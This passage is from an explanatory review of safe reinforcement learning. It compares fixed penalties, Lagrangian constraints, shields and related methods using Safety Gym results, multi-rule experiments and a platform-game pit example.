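They also argue that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which more safety isn't useful. A fixed penalty of 100 gives the agent the same reason to cut its fall rate from 2% to 1% as from 10% to 9%, even if the designer would have accepted 5%. A multiplier shrinks when the agent is well inside the limit, so the agent can go back to earning reward.

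The Safety Gym benchmark has 18 tasks with hazards. A simulated robot (a simple "point", a car or a four-legged "doggo") has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while staying out of marked areas and avoiding obstacles such as fragile vases and moving "gremlins". The layout changes in every episode. Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The table shows averages over all 18 tasks, with three runs per task, relative to plain PPO.

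| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit, while CPO, which recalculates its penalty at every update, often didn't. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO. Lower returns were to be expected, since plain PPO earned part of its return by driving through hazards. But with the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0, even though plain PPO had learned to walk. An agent that meets the constraint but does nothing useful is no better than one that idles because C is too large.

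The benchmark is good evidence that an adjustable penalty can bring costs down to a stated limit, but it doesn't show that constraints are better than fixed penalties. The plain PPO and TRPO agents got no information about costs, and no agent was trained with a fixed penalty.

Ray and colleagues also respond to the more basic criticism that someone still has to write down what counts as a violation. They accept this but suggest that an algorithm could learn the cost function from human judgements, as others have done for rewards. They also expect a separate cost function to carry over between tasks more easily, because "do not hit a human" applies whatever a robot is building. The criticism still applies to the platform game, because if the test for unsafe states misses grass-edged pits, a limit of 5% covers only the brick-edged ones.

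### Several rules at once

Penalties are much harder to tune when there are several kinds of violation. Roy and his co-authors trained a game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven values for each rule.

| Rules | Training runs | Agents that kept the rules and did the task well |
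|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

At 3 million steps per run, the last search used more than a billion steps and found nothing.

Roy and colleagues used a Lagrangian method built on SAC, with each limit written as the share of steps on which an event may happen. A designer can choose this number without trial runs. The agent learned the task under each rule separately, but with all five rules at once it kept the rules and completely failed to do the task. They fixed this by adding a constraint that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Until the agent met this constraint, the constraint's multiplier could also increase the weight of the ordinary reward. The agent then kept all five rules and did the task.

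The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents with five rules trained for 10 million steps and the penalised agents for only 3 million. But some difference between the methods is to be expected, because a Lagrangian method adds only one multiplier per rule and adjusts all the multipliers in the same run.

When a fall ends the attempt, limiting falls per attempt works better than limiting falls per step. If attempts last 200 steps and 5% of them end in a fall, the agent falls once every 4,000 steps. It could halve this per-step rate by waiting an extra 200 steps before each jump, but it would still fall in 5% of attempts.

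The designer also has to choose limits that the agent can meet at the same time. In the pit example, no policy can both fall in at most 1% of attempts and finish at least 90% of them, so both multipliers would keep growing. That growth can make training collapse, as it did when Roy and colleagues told an agent never to touch the ground. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the weights on the reward and the rules to always add up to 1. Ramirez and colleagues see a multiplier that keeps growing as a useful warning that the agent may be unable to meet the constraint.

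### Should constraints be the default?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that deep learning researchers should stop using fixed penalties for requirements that aren't negotiable. They give three reasons.

One mathematical reason to use a constraint is that in some problems no fixed penalty leads to the constrained solution. For example, suppose we want to choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x within a limit. The solution is the x at which sin x equals the limit, but with any fixed penalty on sin x, the best x is either 0 or π/2.

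This objection is weaker in reinforcement learning, because an agent can choose at random between policies. The set of achievable returns and fall rates is then convex, so some fixed penalty always makes the constrained solution one of the best, as a penalty of 40 does for the pit. The objection applies in full if the designer wants a single predictable route. The ladder, which earned 6.5 with a 5% risk, would be the best single route within the limit, but no penalty selects it. A plain Lagrangian method wouldn't select it either, because the method optimises a penalised return at every step. Ramirez and colleagues report the same difficulty in their example, where the plain method didn't converge and they had to add damping.

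The practical reason to use a constraint instead of a penalty is that it can take fewer training runs. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalties tried hit that target, while 15 of 20 step sizes did with the Lagrangian method, though a finer sweep might have found a suitable penalty. In another test, tuning a penalty to make a network sparse enough took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. Neither test involved an agent, so they leave out the main difficulty, which is estimating a fall rate from a few noisy episodes.

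The last reason to use a constraint is accountability, which is the most persuasive reason for a safety requirement. In the pit example, lowering the penalty C from 45 to 35 looks like routine tuning, but it raises the fall rate from 2% to 10%. With a constraint, the designer would have to raise the stated limit from 2% to 10%, which other people can see and object to. A designer who uses a penalty can get most of this benefit by writing down an acceptable fall rate before training, then testing the finished agent against it.

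A penalty is suitable for something the designer merely wants to discourage. If a player loses a few points for falling into a pit and no one has a particular limit on falls in mind, a penalty describes the problem better than a constraint does.

### The case for penalties

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari et al., 2023) defends penalties on practical grounds. Constrained methods usually train a second critic to predict future costs. The cost is zero on almost every step, so this critic needs many violations before its predictions are useful. A penalty is part of the reward, so it needs no second critic and works with value-based algorithms such as DQN as well as with policy gradients.

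A Lagrangian method can also use one critic, trained on the reward minus λ times the cost. But every change in λ then changes what the critic has to learn. An agent with a replay memory also has to store the cost separately, so that the algorithm can apply the current λ to old records. A fixed C avoids both problems.

Marchesini and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach goals without a map, using 11 distance readings. It could drive through obstacles, but each collision counted as a cost. They compared four versions of PPO, including one with an ordinary penalty for collisions and one with a penalty built from hand-written rules, such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forwards". Whenever a rule covered the robot's situation, the algorithm sampled many similar situations and set the penalty to the share in which the network would choose the forbidden action.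 The robot could therefore be penalised before it hit anything.

The researchers then tested the best agent from each run in a new environment. The last column shows the cost divided by the number of goals.

| Method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
| PPO, collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| PPO, rule-based penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
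| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 |

The rule-based penalty was clearly the best of the four. It was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian and reached three times as many goals, but it used knowledge that PPO-Lagrangian didn't have, so the result mostly shows the value of good rules. The ordinary collision penalty is a fairer comparison. It led to 40% more collisions than PPO-Lagrangian but two and a half times as many goals. PPO-Lagrangian's limit was the average cost of the agent with the collision penalty, and a different limit might have given it a better balance between collisions and goals.

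A plain penalty can therefore compete with a constrained method, at least when the constrained method has trouble learning the task. These results don't show that the penalty is safer.

### Penalising only what exceeds the limit

Some methods keep the simplicity of a penalty but build a limit into it. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, add the cost so far to the state the agent receives. The agent then loses reward only in runs whose total cost goes over the limit:

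return of a run = reward, if its cost is within the limit

return of a run = reward − λ × cost, otherwise

In a version of the platform game with three lives and a limit of one fall, the first fall would bring no penalty, the second would bring 2λ, and the third another λ. The state has to include the number of falls so far, because a jump that is a reasonable risk while one more fall is still allowed becomes a bad one after that.

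A smaller penalty weight λ is enough if costs within the limit are not penalised. In an example from the paper, two routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the cost limit is 4. An ordinary penalty applies to all three routes, so the third becomes the best only when 3 − 3λ > 8 − 5λ, or λ > 2.5. If only the first two routes are penalised, λ has to be above 1.

But if the limit applies only to the average cost, neither penalty finds the best policy. Taking a high-cost route half the time would give an average cost of 4 and an average reward of 5.5, more than the third route earns. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ always keeps the average cost within the limit, and give a formula for it. They don't claim that the resulting policy earns the most reward possible within the limit. The formula gives no finite value if some policy can reach the limit in every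 run.

In tests that included a gridworld with pits, the method's DQN and SAC versions met the cost limit after about 1,000 episodes, while two earlier constrained methods didn't meet it. The DQN version starts with a high λ and reduces it by 5% whenever all recent episodes have stayed within the limit, down to a minimum that the designer sets. The method makes no difference when falling into a pit ends the attempt. Each attempt then has either no falls or one, so a limit of zero gives the ordinary penalty and a limit of one gives no penalty.

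### A penalty that rises near the limit

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty that grows gradually as the agent approaches its limit. Let x be the average cost minus the limit. The penalty is then

ηx, if x is zero or more

ηα(exp(x/α) − 1), if x is negative

Here η sets the size of the penalty (not the step size, as before) and α sets how early the penalty begins to matter. Inside the limit, the second line is negative, so the agent gets a small bonus for being safe. The bonus levels off at ηα, so the agent has little reason to keep getting safer once it is well inside the limit. Beyond the limit, the penalty grows linearly. The change depends on how close the agent is to the limit, not on how long it has been training.

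The curve solves a problem that a fixed penalty can't. In the pit example, suppose that η is 80, α is 0.01 and x is the fall rate. Replacing detours with jumps earns 40 points per unit of fall rate. The agent gains from taking more risk until the slope of the penalty is also 40, which happens when exp(x/α) = 0.5, at a fall rate of about 4.3%. The best policy therefore jumps in 29% of attempts and earns 6.7 points. No other mix of jumps and detours does as well, because the penalty applies to the average fall rate and gets steeper as it rises, whereas the fixed penalty C is the same for every fall.

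According to the paper, its method has the same solution as the constrained problem if η is at least as large as the right multiplier. In the pit example, the two solutions match exactly only when η is 40. At higher values, the agent stays a little inside the limit, which may be an advantage in practice.

Hazra and colleagues compared their method with others, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, on three sets of simulated robot tasks, and report that it had the lowest violations overall in two of them. But they used a different α for each set (0.5, 0.1 and 1.0), and with α at 0.1 the agents earned more reward but often broke the limit. The designer therefore still has to tune α, and the method also needs a second critic to estimate the cost.

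### Blocking the action

With a penalty or a constraint, the agent learns about a catastrophic state, such as a pit, by falling in. A shield, which replaces unsafe actions before they are carried out, can prevent the fall. But if the agent gets no feedback when the shield replaces an action, it has no reason to stop choosing bad ones. It may run at the pit every time and depend on the shield to stop it, in which case it will fall in when the designer removes the shield.

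SAILR, a method from Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, deals with this by blocking the action and penalising the agent as well. It needs a backup policy, which is a way of behaving that is very likely to be safe but doesn't have to earn any reward. In the platform game, this might be to stop and walk back from the edge. Training then works as follows:

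1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The algorithm estimates how much riskier this action is than following the backup policy.
3. If the difference is small enough, the game carries out the action as usual.
4. If it is too large, the backup policy takes over and brings the character to safety. In the agent's training data, the episode ends there with a reward of −1.

An ordinary algorithm such as PPO learns from this data. The agent can collect hundreds of examples of bad actions without falling, and it can't benefit from being rescued, because it never receives the rewards the backup policy earns.

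Wagener and colleagues prove two guarantees for an agent that has learned nearly the best policy under these rules. They apply to the finished agent without its shield. Its risk is at most that of the backup policy, plus a small learning error ε. And compared with any other policy, it loses at most

2P / (1 − γ) + ε

in return, where P is the probability that the rule would have overridden that other policy at some point. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the rule would override the best policy 10% of the time, the agent could lose up to 20 points plus ε. If it would override the best policy every time, the bound is 200 and guarantees nothing.

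In simulated robot tasks, training with SAILR produced only a small fraction of the unsafe episodes that several standard methods did, and the trained agents performed well without intervention.

### How much a shield should allow

A shield that allows no extra risk would block every jump, because walking away from a pit is always safer than jumping it. The agent would then idle because of the shield instead of the penalty, and would never reach the flag.

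A permissive filter avoids this by blocking an action only if every continuation leads to a violation. When outcomes are certain, a perfect filter of this kind doesn't lower the reward an agent can earn without failing, because a policy that never fails never takes an action the filter would block.

Yun and colleagues' method comes fairly close to this ideal, and their simulated vehicle followed its winding path much more closely than one with a more restrictive filter. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer is designed for a similar purpose and alters actions as little as it can.

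When outcomes are random, every route across the pit has some risk, so a filter that allowed no risk would block them all. The designer has to set an acceptable risk, as with a constraint. A threshold of 5% per attempt would allow the detour and block the jump. The agent would earn 5.8 points instead of the 7.0 it earns with the mixture, but the risk limit would hold on every attempt, not only on average.

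### What each method needs

A penalty needs a test that detects a fall after it has happened, and a value for C. A Lagrangian method needs the same test, a limit, usually a second critic, and enough attempts to measure the fall rate. If the limit is 5% and the agent is exactly at it, a batch of 100 attempts contains about five falls, though anywhere from one to nine would be normal. If the limit is 0.1%, most batches contain no falls, and λ drops after each batch without a fall, even if the agent is exactly at the limit. Very strict limits are therefore hard to enforce this way.

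A shield has to predict a fall while the agent can still avoid it. It can use a model of the game, such as the emulator in the Atari shield of Giacobbe and colleagues. It can also use a backup policy and an estimate of how risky each action is compared with that policy, or a detector trained on examples, such as the Blocker of Saunders and colleagues. Mistakes matter more than with a penalty, because a shield that misses a fall lets it happen, whereas a penalty test that misses one fall in a hundred only slightly weakens the agent's training signal.

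A constraint with a violation limit of zero has little advantage over a large fixed penalty, except that it makes the goal explicit. If the task can't be done without risk, the designer has to choose a limit above zero.

The table gives a starting point for each situation. "Model" includes an emulator that the shield can use to look ahead.

| Are falls in training tolerable? | Is there a known violation limit? | Is there a model or backup policy? | What to try first |
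|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Either | A fixed penalty, with a sweep over C |
| Yes | Yes, above zero | Either | A Lagrangian method, with a second constraint on completed levels if the agent idles |
| Yes | Yes, zero | No | A large fixed penalty, if the task can be done without risk |
| Yes | Yes, zero | Yes | A large fixed penalty during training, and a shield afterwards |
| No | No | Yes | A permissive shield, with a penalty for each blocked action |
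| No | Yes | Yes | The same, with the shield's threshold set from the limit |
| No | Either | No | None of these yet: build a simulator, or have a person block dangerous actions |
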